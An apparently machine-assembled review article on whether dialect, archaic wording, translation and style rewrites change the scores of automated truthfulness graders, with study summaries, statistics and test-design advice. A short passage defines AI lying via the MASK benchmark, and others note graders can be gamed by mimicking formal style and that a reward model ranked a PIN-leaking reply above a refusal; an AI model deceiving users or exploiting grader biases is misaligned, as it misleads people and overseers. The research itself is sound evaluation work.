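# Do dialect, archaic prose and other unusual wording mislead automated truthfulness graders?

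## What a truthfulness grader does and how wording could mislead it

A truthfulness grader is an automated system whose score or verdict people take as a sign that a statement is true or an answer is correct. AI developers use these graders to score a model's answers on a test, guide a model's training, and block false claims before they reach readers. Most current graders run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next.

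A large share of that text is edited standard English, as are most of the tests researchers use to check graders. People also state facts in dialects, English they learned as adults, text-message shorthand, other languages, and three-hundred-year-old prose. A claim about the world is equally true in all of these, but whether it gets the same score depends on the kind of grader and on what counts as a wrong score.

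### The kinds of grader

Four kinds are in common use, and LLM judges come in two versions.

| Grader | Receives | Returns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a reference | Question, known correct answer, answer to grade | Verdict or rating | Tests with an answer key |
| LLM judge without a reference | Question and answer, sometimes search results | Verdict or rating | Open-ended tests, fact-checking |
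| Reward model | Prompt and response | One number | Training another model |
| Trained classifier | An article, or an answer and its reference | Label or probability | Fake-news detection, marking short answers |
| Probe | An LLM's internal activations as it reads a statement | Probability that the statement is true | Research, monitoring for errors |

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to score a text or choose between two. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write the version with an answer key as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. The judge then mostly has to decide whether c means the same as r.

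Without r, the judge must rely on what it learned in training. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four judges rate known-correct and known-wrong answers for truthfulness from 1 to 5. When the prompt included the correct answer, correct answers averaged 4.90 and wrong ones 1.60. Without it, the averages were 3.91 and 2.32, so the gap shrank from 3.30 points to 1.59. All four judges were small models from 2024, and the gap would probably shrink less for a current frontier model. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a *SpongeBob SquarePants* character, calling it "a well-documented fact", and reversed its verdict once web search results named Johnny Depp.

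A reference answer leaves less room for wording to matter, but judges sometimes override it. Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference anyway. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while that of its successor, GPT-5, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

A reward model is typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). It learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rejected Dialects* that the score stands in for a quality such as helpfulness or safety, and truth is at most one part of what it measures. Some tests try to isolate how well reward models judge truth. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward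 models, has a factuality section that sets accurate answers against inaccurate ones. GPT-4o sorted the answers into the two groups, so the benchmark's accuracy labels themselves come from an LLM judge.

A trained classifier learns one narrow task from labelled examples. A fake-news detector estimates the probability that an article is false. An answer-equivalence classifier decides whether a candidate answer matches the reference r, as the LLM judge does, but with less compute.

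A probe takes a language model's activations (the numbers inside the network) as input, rather than the text itself. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) show an LLM a medical question with an answer and ask whether the answer is correct. They then feed the activations at the last word-piece of the prompt to a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns them into a probability. They evaluate the probe with AUROC, the chance that a random correct example scores above a random incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

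### Truth, honesty and quality

Truthfulness depends on whether a statement matches the world, and honesty on whether it matches what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. It takes an AI model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie. A model that gives the wrong boiling point of water because of misleading training data is therefore honest but untruthful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls this incompetence and reserves "dishonesty" for stating what the system assesses to be false.

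Definitions of lying vary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats lies as a subset of untruths, whereas the formula S ≠ B also covers a speaker who means to deceive but happens to say something true.

Ren and colleagues complain that developers often read truthfulness tests as honesty tests. The distinction matters because, across 27 models, the rank correlation with computing power used in training was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. A grader that sees only the statement can measure accuracy but not honesty.

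Much of the evidence on dialect concerns a third thing, general quality. A reward model may score a correct answer lower in African American English than in Standard English without misjudging the facts, because it may have learned a stylistic preference from the people who rated its training data. That can still be unfair, but wording causes a mistake about truth only if it raises a false answer's score above a true one's, or moves an answer across a cut-off that someone uses to decide what counts as true. Mire and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a reward model ranks the better answer first within each dialect and whether it scores one dialect's version of the same text higher.

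Stylistic preferences can affect how reward models score correctness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, and the accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. (Hedging also changes how far the speaker commits to the claim, so this did not test wording alone.) A score labelled as factuality may not measure truth either. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five factuality training methods and found that the rewards favoured length, format or brevity. One reward gave credit for any claim supported by evidence, even if it was irrelevant, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained irrelevant claims.

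### Registers and dialects

A register is a way of wording content that suits a setting, a period or a group. Mishra and colleagues, following the linguist Douglas Biber, stress that the meaning stays the same while vocabulary and syntax change. Their four examples are textbook prose, a patient's plain sentences, a doctor's clipped notes and internet chat with "tbh" and "lol". In its broad sense, the term also covers dialect and archaic wording.

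A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or social group and has its own regular grammar. African American English, which Mire and colleagues call African American Language, has distinct grammar and pronunciation. In one of their examples, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The missing "is" follows a rule and is not a mistake. Speakers can drop "is" where Standard English allows a contraction, such as "What's", and they keep it where Standard English does not, as at the end of "I know where it is."

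Archaic prose follows the vocabulary, spelling and grammar of an earlier period, and was often the standard of its day. Non-native English is written by people who learned another language first. It often carries over patterns from that language, such as missing articles, and varies more from writer to writer than a dialect does. Translation changes the wording most, because it replaces every word, but the content stays the same, so a grader of facts should give the same score, as with the other kinds of wording.

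### Register invariance

That demand has a compact form. Let x be a text, s(x) the grader's score for it, and T a rewriting that changes the wording only. The grader is register-invariant if

s(x) = s(T(x))

for every such x and T. Researchers test this on paired texts, two versions of one text with the same meaning.

Most LLM judges cannot meet a requirement of exact equality, because their scores vary even when they grade the same answer twice. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran three judges twice on the same answers and found that scores moved by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wording effect has to be distinguishable from that noise. The condition on T is also harder to meet than it looks. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) points out that changing "considerably" to "dramatically"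 makes a claim stronger, and that a rational checker should then find it less likely that the evidence supports the claim, so a lower score after such an edit is correct.

Invariance to wording seems the right standard for a grader of claims, although there is a case for letting style count. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models tell truth from falsehood partly by inferring what sort of source is speaking. Reliable publishers share features, perhaps including formality, and a model can learn the cluster. In one test, a probe on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, predicted from the question alone whether the coming answer would be truthful, and did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. If formal text is more reliable on average, a grader that does not know a fact gains something by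 trusting formality. But that correlation is between sources, so it does not help a grader compare two versions of the same claim, and anyone who can imitate an encyclopaedia can exploit it.

How familiar the wording is to a grader could also matter. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word-piece that came next. Dialect and archaic prose will usually score high. The findings so far on perplexity and LLM judges do not directly concern truth. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier findings that LLM judges are more generous than human raters to low-perplexity text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that allowing for predictability shrinks a judge's measured preference for its own model family by 61%, but the cause remains open because good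 text may be easier to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini's own experiment, on short stories, found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant barely strengthens the preference for predictable text.

Evidence from tasks closer to judging truth is mixed. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found that small models judge news articles much less accurately after a sensational rewrite but about as well after a sober one. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), by contrast, rewriting 50 genuine gossip articles in a hard-news style had little consistent effect. The share that DeepSeek-V3.2 called fake stayed at 10%, while the share for GPT-5.2 rose from 22% to 32%. A bias against gossipy style would have made that share fall.

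### Score shift and loss of discrimination

When invariance fails, it can fail in two ways with different consequences. A *score shift* is a uniform rise or fall in scores for one register. A *loss of discrimination* is a weaker ability to tell true from false in that register. Guerra and colleagues use a statistical model that keeps the two apart. A judge's rating depends on

α(θ − β),

where θ is the quality of the answer, β the judge's severity and α how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad. They estimate α and β for each judge, but the same formula works for registers. A higher β for archaic text lowers every score by the same amount, while a smaller α draws true and false claims together.

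The following example and its scores are invented. The true claim is "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and the false one is "Water boils at 60 °C at sea level." The archaic version of the true claim is "At the level of the sea, water doth boil at an hundred degrees of Celsius", and the archaic version of the false one replaces "an hundred degrees" with "threescore degrees". The grader accepts anything that scores above 0.5.

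| Case | True claim | False claim | Gap | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | True claim only |
| Archaic wording, score shift | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Neither |
| Archaic wording, loss of discrimination | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | Both |

Under the score shift, both claims lose 0.25 and the true claim fails. The grader still separates the claims as well as before, so a threshold of 0.25 for archaic text would fix the error. When the grader loses discrimination, both claims pass. Only a threshold between 0.52 and 0.55 would separate them, and that range is barely wider than the run-to-run noise that Feng and colleagues measured.

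Common summary figures can hide either problem. *Pairwise accuracy*, how often a grader scores the better of two answers higher, is perfect in all three rows. The average score drops from 0.50 to 0.25 under the shift but hardly changes under lost discrimination (0.535). The *acceptance rate*, the share of texts that pass the threshold, falls from one in two to none under the shift and rises to two in two under lost discrimination.

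A grader can have high pairwise accuracy in two languages and still accept far more responses in one than in the other. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, applied one threshold to professionally translated safety data. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, yet it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One response that went along with the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed. These scores concern safety, not truth, but the same arithmetic applies to truthfulness scores. The less familiar language was also the one favored here, so unusual wording does not always lower a text's score.

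Saying that wording "fooled" a grader is ambiguous, because the grader may have rejected a true answer or accepted a false one. Feng and colleagues call these errors strict and lenient, and graders differ in which they make more often, even before the register changes. Exact matching against an answer key, the crudest method they tried, made only strict errors. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, partly because they paraphrased the key, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which passed any answer containing the reference, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. In their larger test, the LLM judges made mainly strict errors, while two answer-equivalence classifiers, BEM and PEDANTS, made mainly lenient ones.

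Averaging strict and lenient error can completely hide a wording effect. Feng and colleagues measure strict error as how far a true answer's score falls below 1, and lenient error as the score a false answer receives. For the water claims in plain wording, both errors are 0.30. After the score shift, strict error is 0.55 and lenient error is 0.05, so the average is still 0.30.

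## How researchers test whether wording changes a score

A paired-text test needs four texts per question: the true answer and the false answer, each written in both registers. Without all four, researchers can't separate a shift in the grader's scores from a loss of its ability to tell true answers from false ones.

The harder part is rewriting a text so that only its register changes. Two large effects described below disappeared once the researchers corrected their texts.

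### Making the pairs

Rule-based conversion gives researchers the most control. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned linguists' descriptions of African American English into a program that covers 11 features. It parses a Standard English sentence and edits it wherever the conditions for a feature hold. "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". "He doesn't have a camera" becomes "He don't have no camera", but the program adds the second negative only when the object is indefinite. It also changes vocabulary and spelling, for instance replacing "these" with "dese", using a dictionary of 1,988 word pairs drawn from Twitter posts.

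Three speakers from Atlanta checked 2,556 converted sentences. A majority accepted at least 91.4% of the edits for every rule they judged. All three accepted between 57.9% and 85.3%, depending on the rule, and their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They judged whether the words and their order made sense, which is a question about grammar. Whether a converted sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original depends mostly on the design of the rules. The speakers did not check the dictionary swaps.

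Researchers can also apply one dialect rule at a time. Ziems and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Among items the model had got right, introducing double negatives such as "don't have no" made 6.9% of its answers wrong. Uninflected verbs, as in "She study linguistics", made 2.9% wrong.

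Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, extended the method to 189 features and 50 dialects. The features come from an atlas in which linguists record how common each one is in each variety of English, and the program applies common features more often than rare ones. Speakers checked 92 of the rules and, by majority vote, judged each one right more than 81% of the time. Whole sentences were right less often. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, where the program makes more edits per sentence. Even a small error rate per edit matters when a sentence has many edits. If a sentence gets eight independent edits, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is only 66%.

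The program changed only 21.6% of the 7,983 questions when converting them to Chicano English. Most of the original and converted pairs were therefore identical, so a 5-point effect on the changed questions would shift the average over all questions by about 1 point.

Grammar rules miss spellings that reflect pronunciation, which are common in typed African American English. *PhonATe*, a tool built by Deas, Grieser and colleagues, adds them. According to Mire and colleagues, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserved meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. Mire's team used PhonATe in addition to VALUE to build the test set for their reward models. They first removed 1,142 items, mainly about programming, because converting a keyword would break the code.

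A language model can rewrite text more fluently than rules can, and into registers for which nobody has written rules. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test email assistants rather than graders. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote each request in styles such as formal, casual and indirect, while the rule-based Multi-VALUE produced four dialects. But a model may change more than the style. An earlier neural rewriter that Ziems and colleagues tried for African American English invented some details and deleted others.

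Texts by real speakers avoid these problems but rarely have truth labels. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people had translated African American English, mostly tweets, into Standard English. These pairs have no truth labels, so they can show whether wording shifts a score but not whether it makes a grader worse at telling true from false. They are still a valuable check, because all 17 reward models preferred Standard English in the machine-converted pairs, but only 6 did in the human-written ones.

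A compromise is to have speakers correct the machine's output, as in VALUE, where they approved each conversion or wrote their own. RoBERTa's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews was 94.6% in Standard English, 92.4% after machine conversion and 92.0% on the corrected set. Machine conversion alone gave roughly the right result here, although about two thirds of the corrected reviews were machine conversions that the speakers had approved.

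Comparisons between languages rely on translation. Zhou and colleagues used professional translators for their Ukrainian safety data, which is usually the safest way to keep the meaning. But translators tend to write in the standard variety, so their translations are of little use for testing dialects of the target language. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, covered 60 varieties in ten language groups, mostly by machine translation. They also asked a Bengali speaker from Dhaka to restate sentences aloud in casual speech, and transcribed the recordings with speech recognition. This method captures how a person talks, but the resulting text mixes dialect features with transcription errors.

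### What can go wrong in a pair

Conversion rules sometimes change words that speakers would leave alone. Ziems and colleagues point out that a rule that drops possessive endings should not change the brand name Reese's Pieces. In a factual test, such an error can alter the name that makes an answer correct. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues masked usernames, addresses, times and event names before conversion and restored them afterwards.

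Automatic similarity scores are a quick way to filter out rewordings that change a sentence's meaning, but they can miss a lost negation. For example, rewriting "The drug does not cause headaches" in dialect as "The drug don't cause no headaches" keeps the meaning, while "The drug does cause headaches" reverses it. If the score is the share of distinct words that two sentences have in common, the dialect version scores 4/8 = 0.50 against the original, and the reversed version scores 5/6 = 0.83. Scores based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) are less crude, but removing one "not" may still change them very little.

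Chen and colleagues used stricter filters. A program checked that each new version kept every number and protected name, and then GPT-5.4 judged whether it asked for exactly the same information as the original. Two of the researchers also independently labelled whether 120 variants had the same intent as the originals, and they agreed on all of them. This check covered only style rewrites, not dialect conversions.

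Using a model to filter the test pairs is questionable when the experiment is about graders. If the filtering model misreads a dialect, it will reject the pairs that similar graders would misread, and the remaining pairs will make those graders look more robust than they are.

VALUE may also exaggerate dialect, as its creators acknowledge. It inserts dialect features almost wherever the grammar allows, whereas real speakers use more or fewer of them depending on the setting. Chen's team likewise ran Multi-VALUE at full density and called this a deliberate worst case.

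Language models, by contrast, tend to underuse dialect features. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) ran an automatic detector for five dialect features on conversation turns. It found at least one feature in 14% of 100 turns by people but in only 5.0% to 7.5% of the model-written turns, where the features came in bursts. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar underuse in three older models, along with stereotyped content. Rule-based tests therefore probably overstate the effect of dialect as people write it, while model-written tests may understate it.

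Naturalness ratings are of limited help. In one example from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), raters gave a human-written text beginning "Somebody going get bust for them new breads" a score of 1.0 for human-likeness and gave ChatGPT's version 4.5.

### Controls

Any rewriting can change a grader's score, so a good experiment includes a paraphrase in the same register. If the paraphrase lowers the score as much as the dialect does, dialect is not the cause. Chen and colleagues compared plain rewrites of this kind with the original requests 12 times, using their main model. Only one comparison showed a significant difference at the 5% level, with a concise rewrite lowering the score by 9 points on one benchmark. Indirect wording lowered the score on the same benchmark by 22.4 points, far more than rewriting alone did.

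Random typos help researchers tell whether a grader reacts to a particular dialect or to any unfamiliar wording. The typos should alter about as many words as the dialect rules do. Chen's team used a related control, a set of grammatical errors typical of learners and not associated with any community. On questions about emails, these errors lowered scores by 1.8 points, while the four dialects lowered them by 3.0 on average. Dialect may have an effect beyond that of errors, but the 1.8-point drop was not significant, and only a direct test of the 1.2-point difference could show whether the dialects had a larger effect.

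Researchers can have a second model rewrite the answers to see whether a result depends on how the first model writes. If an effect appears with one model's texts but not the other's, the texts are the first thing to check. Someone also has to confirm by hand that rewriting hasn't changed whether each answer is true.

### Two effects that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, suspected that LLM judges penalize hedges such as "I think" and "probably" in several languages. In their pilot, GPT-4o-mini, which could see the reference answer, accepted 95% of correct answers with assertive wording but only 60% of those with a hedge. When they read through the errors, however, they found that some of the Hindi templates were so unnatural or ambiguous that the judge could plausibly have misread them.

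The researchers repaired the templates and built PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark of 5,120 short factual answers. It has 320 questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), each with correct and incorrect answers in assertive and hedged wording. The same judge now accepted 99.84% of the assertive correct answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. Seven of its ten remaining errors came from a bad label, because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer when the correct answer was "Moon".

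The templates may not account for the whole change. The pilot's 80 texts came from only five questions. The 95% and 60% were 19 and 12 answers out of 20, so one awkward question could produce much of that gap. The final questions were also very easy for a judge with the answer key, so wording was unlikely to change a verdict.

After the repair, the judge still preferred the assertive answer when both were correct, picking it in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. It chose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only 2 of 1,280 cases. Researchers who tested only single verdicts would therefore conclude that this judge is insensitive to hedging, while those who tested pairwise choices would find it heavily biased.

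*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a fault that survived much more checking. Judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, and GLM-5.2 did so for 96% of English items but only 64% of Turkish ones. The gap persisted when Ballı went from 50 Turkish items to 500, and it seemed plausible because GLM's developers appeared to have trained it on little Turkish. In a further experiment, Gemini replaced DeepSeek as the writer of the Turkish answers, and GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%. Ballı took this for an interaction between the writing model and the judge.

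Ballı then read the texts and found that a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut off DeepSeek's answers after five tokens (word-pieces). Of the supposedly false answers, 81% were the start of a phrase such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. The larger sample had made the measurement more precise without correcting this fault. After Ballı raised the limit, GLM chose correctly every time on a fresh set of 80.

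Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 texts per condition before computing anything, and reporting their lengths. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the number a researcher must read to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 30%, that means checking 13 texts, so 20 are plenty to catch a rewriter that fails this often. Catching one that loses the negation in 5% of texts takes 90, but even a fault of that size could by itself produce the kind of gap these studies look for.

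False answers are easier to check if a program makes them by changing a number in the true answer, because a simple string comparison shows whether the number changed. Ballı deliberately skipped the change in 20 of 50 sentences, and the comparison found all 20.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

When a grader returns a number, the analysis starts from the difference within each pair,

dᵢ = s(T(xᵢ)) − s(xᵢ).

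Both texts in a pair make the same claim, so subtracting one score from the other removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The mean difference estimates the effect, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. Chen and colleagues ran their agents three times per condition and averaged the runs before subtracting. Averaging also makes sense for LLM judges, because their scores vary from run to run too.

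When the grader's verdict is simply right or wrong, only the pairs where it changed matter. Let b be the number of pairs that the grader got right in Standard English and wrong in the dialect, and c the number that went the other way. McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than fair coin flips would explain. Its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With b = 47 and c = 24, it is 529/71 ≈ 7.5, for a p-value of about 0.006. A figure that counts only b can mislead. The 6.9% of verdicts that double negatives spoiled in the VALUE experiment is one, because it leaves out any wrong verdicts that became right, and so it probably overstates the net loss of accuracy.

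The number of pairs a study needs depends on how often verdicts flip as well as on the net drop. Suppose 8% of pairs flip from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The total share of flips is D = 0.12 and the net drop is δ = 0.04. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a drop that is really there),

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²))² / δ² = (0.679 + 0.289)² / 0.0016 ≈ 586,

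or roughly 590 pairs.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net drop | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 4 points | about 590 |
| 16% | 12% | 4 points | about 1,370 |
| 7% | 5% | 2 points | about 2,350 |

The middle row could describe a noisy judge whose verdicts often change for no good reason. Even then, pairing greatly reduces the number of texts needed. With different questions in each register, detecting a fall from 80% to 76% would take about 1,680 texts per register. These figures assume that every pair comes from a separate question, which is why the 80 texts in the PolyJudge pilot provided much less evidence than their number suggests.

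Testing many models or dialects at once produces false alarms. With 17 unbiased reward models and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 58%. Mire and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/17 (about 0.003), the next below 0.05/16, and so on until one fails. Chen's main results are 42 comparisons with uncorrected p-values. About two of these would be significant by chance even if wording had no effect, which is a reason for caution about the weaker results, such as the 2.6-point drop for Singapore English on email questions.

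Wording may affect a grader's scores even when a test finds no statistically significant gap. In Chen's test on 50 tool-using conversations, the success rate was 8.7 points lower with emotional wording, but the difference was not statistically significant.

To show that a grader is invariant to wording, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance what size of gap would matter, say 3 points or more. One test must then rule out a drop of that size, and another a rise. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3. Suppose 6% of pairs flip each way, so the observed gap is zero. With 590 pairs, the interval is ±2.3 points and the grader passes, but with 100 pairs it is ±5.7 points, which is too wide to distinguish invariance from a sizeable bias. The repaired PolyJudge passes easily. At most three of its 1,280 pairs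 of correct answers changed verdict, so any gap for that judge on those questions is probably well under one point.

### The human yardstick

When a rewrite of a factual claim keeps its meaning, the original answer key still applies, so nobody has to judge the new version. But wording can change the right answer for toxicity or quality, so researchers need people who know the dialect to judge those rewrites.

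Faisal and colleagues measure consistency separately from agreement with people. Three small models rated the toxicity of the same statements in all 60 varieties. On average, they scored 96.2% for consistency across dialects and 99.4% across standard languages, but they matched the human ratings only 49.2% of the time. A judge can evidently give the same wrong rating in every dialect. The published version, Faisal et al. (2025), tested five models and still found that low agreement with people was the most persistent problem.

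The two consistency scores are less impressive than they look. The score for standard languages is 1 minus the variance of the accuracies. A judge with 40% accuracy in half the languages and 60% in the other half has a variance of 0.01, so it scores 99%. The dialect score is 1 minus the average gap in accuracy between a dialect and its standard variety. This is stricter, but it misses changes in individual verdicts that cancel out. People rated the original English statements, so some of the disagreement may come from translation.

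People do not always agree with each other either. Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, had language models answer 1,000 prompts in each of four English dialects and in West Frisian, a language of the Netherlands closely related to English. Three native speakers of each variety then passed or failed each answer on criteria including correct dialect, accuracy, grammar and completeness, and five LLM judges did the same. The table gives agreement among the speakers as AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pass rates are averages over the four models that wrote the answers.

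| Variety | Agreement among people (AC1) | Answers people passed | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.98 | 92% | 83.7% |
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 97% | 79.6% |
| Geordie (Newcastle area) | 0.67 | 61% | 59.7% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 28% | 76.6% |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 40% | 55.5% |

Among the English dialects, automated judges matched people best where people agreed with each other. Li and de Wynter attribute this to the number of speakers and to how subtle the differences between dialects are. A dialect with few speakers has less text to learn from and less consensus about what is correct, and a judge trained on those speakers' labels learns their inconsistencies.

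The pass rates suggest that the judges performed less well than their accuracy implies. A judge that passed every answer would have been right about 92% of the time in African American English and 97% in Yorkshire English. In Cornish English, a judge that failed every answer would have been right about 60% of the time. Giving every answer the same verdict in this way would have beaten the average judge in all four English dialects. The 
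judges did better only in West Frisian, where they scored 76.6%, compared with 72% for failing every answer. High accuracy in a dialect where nearly every answer is good is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

Training on the speakers' labels helped more in some language varieties than in others. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, agreement with people rose from 0.15 to 0.40 in Cornish English and from 0.45 to 0.54 in West Frisian, but barely changed in Geordie (0.41 to 0.42). The trained judge was right 91.6% of the time in African American English, about the same as if it had passed everything.

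## Reward models and African American English

Developers train reward models on answers that people have ranked, and very few of those answers are in African American English. Mire and colleagues checked this with a classifier, built from tweets and US census data, that gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the dialect. Texts by speakers of the dialect, mostly tweets, averaged 0.39. The public training data behind 13 reward models averaged between 0.05 and 0.08. A model with so little exposure might misjudge answers in the dialect, or judge them well but give them lower scores.

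The team tested 17 reward models for both effects and for whether they score an answer higher when it is in the user's own dialect.

### Accuracy after conversion

Mire's team used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They converted all three texts into African American English with VALUE and PhonATe, then counted how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. The average drop was 4 points, a net loss of about 74 items, and the largest was 7 points. The most accurate model in Standard English, internlm2-20b-reward, fell from 89% to 85%.

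In one of the flipped items, the conversion left the prompt, "Divide 45 by 9", and the wrong answer, "22.5", unchanged. It turned the correct answer, "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5", into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". A small model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, scored the correct answer higher in Standard English but scored "22.5" higher after conversion. The conversion dropped the "is" between "9" and "5", which might confuse a human reader too.

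The conversion marked only one of the two answers as dialect, and this can turn a mere dislike of dialect spelling into a ranking error. Suppose each edit lowers a score by c, and the better and worse answers receive m₁ and m₂ edits. The gap between them then changes from g to

g − c(m₁ − m₂).

If both answers receive the same number of edits, the gap between their scores stays the same, but three edits to the better answer and none to the worse can reverse a narrow lead. In four of the eight flipped examples that Mire and colleagues print, the conversion changed at most one word of the worse answer. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the share among all flipped items may be quite different.

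The sum is also the only one of the eight with a factually right and a factually wrong answer. The others concern whether a model should answer and how cautiously. For example, after conversion, one reward model scored a response that gave out a partner's iPhone PIN above a refusal. RewardBench mixes helpfulness, safety and reasoning, and Mire's team gives no results by category, so the 4-point drop can't be read as a loss of factual accuracy. Their filter for programming items also counted LaTeX, which is common in maths answers, as code, so it probably removed some of the items that would have been most useful for measuring factual accuracy.

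### Preference between two versions of one answer

The team compared each model's scores for the converted answers with its scores for the Standard English originals. All 17 models scored the originals higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large).

On the 2,365 human-written pairs, six models significantly preferred the Standard English version, nine preferred the African American English one, and two had no clear preference. The table shows five of the models. Negative numbers in the last column indicate a preference for African American English.

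| Reward model | Accuracy in Standard English | Change after conversion | Preference for Standard English, converted pairs | Preference for Standard English, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79% | −2 points | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% | −4 points | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 82% | −7 points | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 74% | −5 points | 0.47 | −0.65 |
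| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 70% | −6 points | 0.44 | 0.34 |

RM-Mistral-7B had the strongest preference for Standard English on converted text but lost only 2 points of accuracy, which was not significant. BTRM-Qwen2-7B had a preference less than half as strong and lost 7 points. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the size of the preference and the loss of accuracy is about −0.2. The models with the strongest preference did not lose the most accuracy, as they should have if lower scores for dialect spelling caused most of the ranking errors. The preference and the loss of accuracy therefore look like largely separate problems, at least on this text.

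### Why the converted and human-written pairs disagree

One explanation is that the models dislike the conversion more than the dialect. PhonATe's respellings sometimes produce a different English word. In the printed examples, "types" became "tops", "manage" became "manned" and "each other" became "eat otha". One refusal changed from "I cannot fulfill that request" to "I cannot fulfill no request", which turns down everything. The dialect classifier barely registered the conversion either. It gave the better answers an average of 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after, while the Standard English translations of the tweets scored 0.19. (The classifier probably responds to topic as well as grammar, and a chatbot's explanation of identity theft doesn't read like a tweet in any dialect.)

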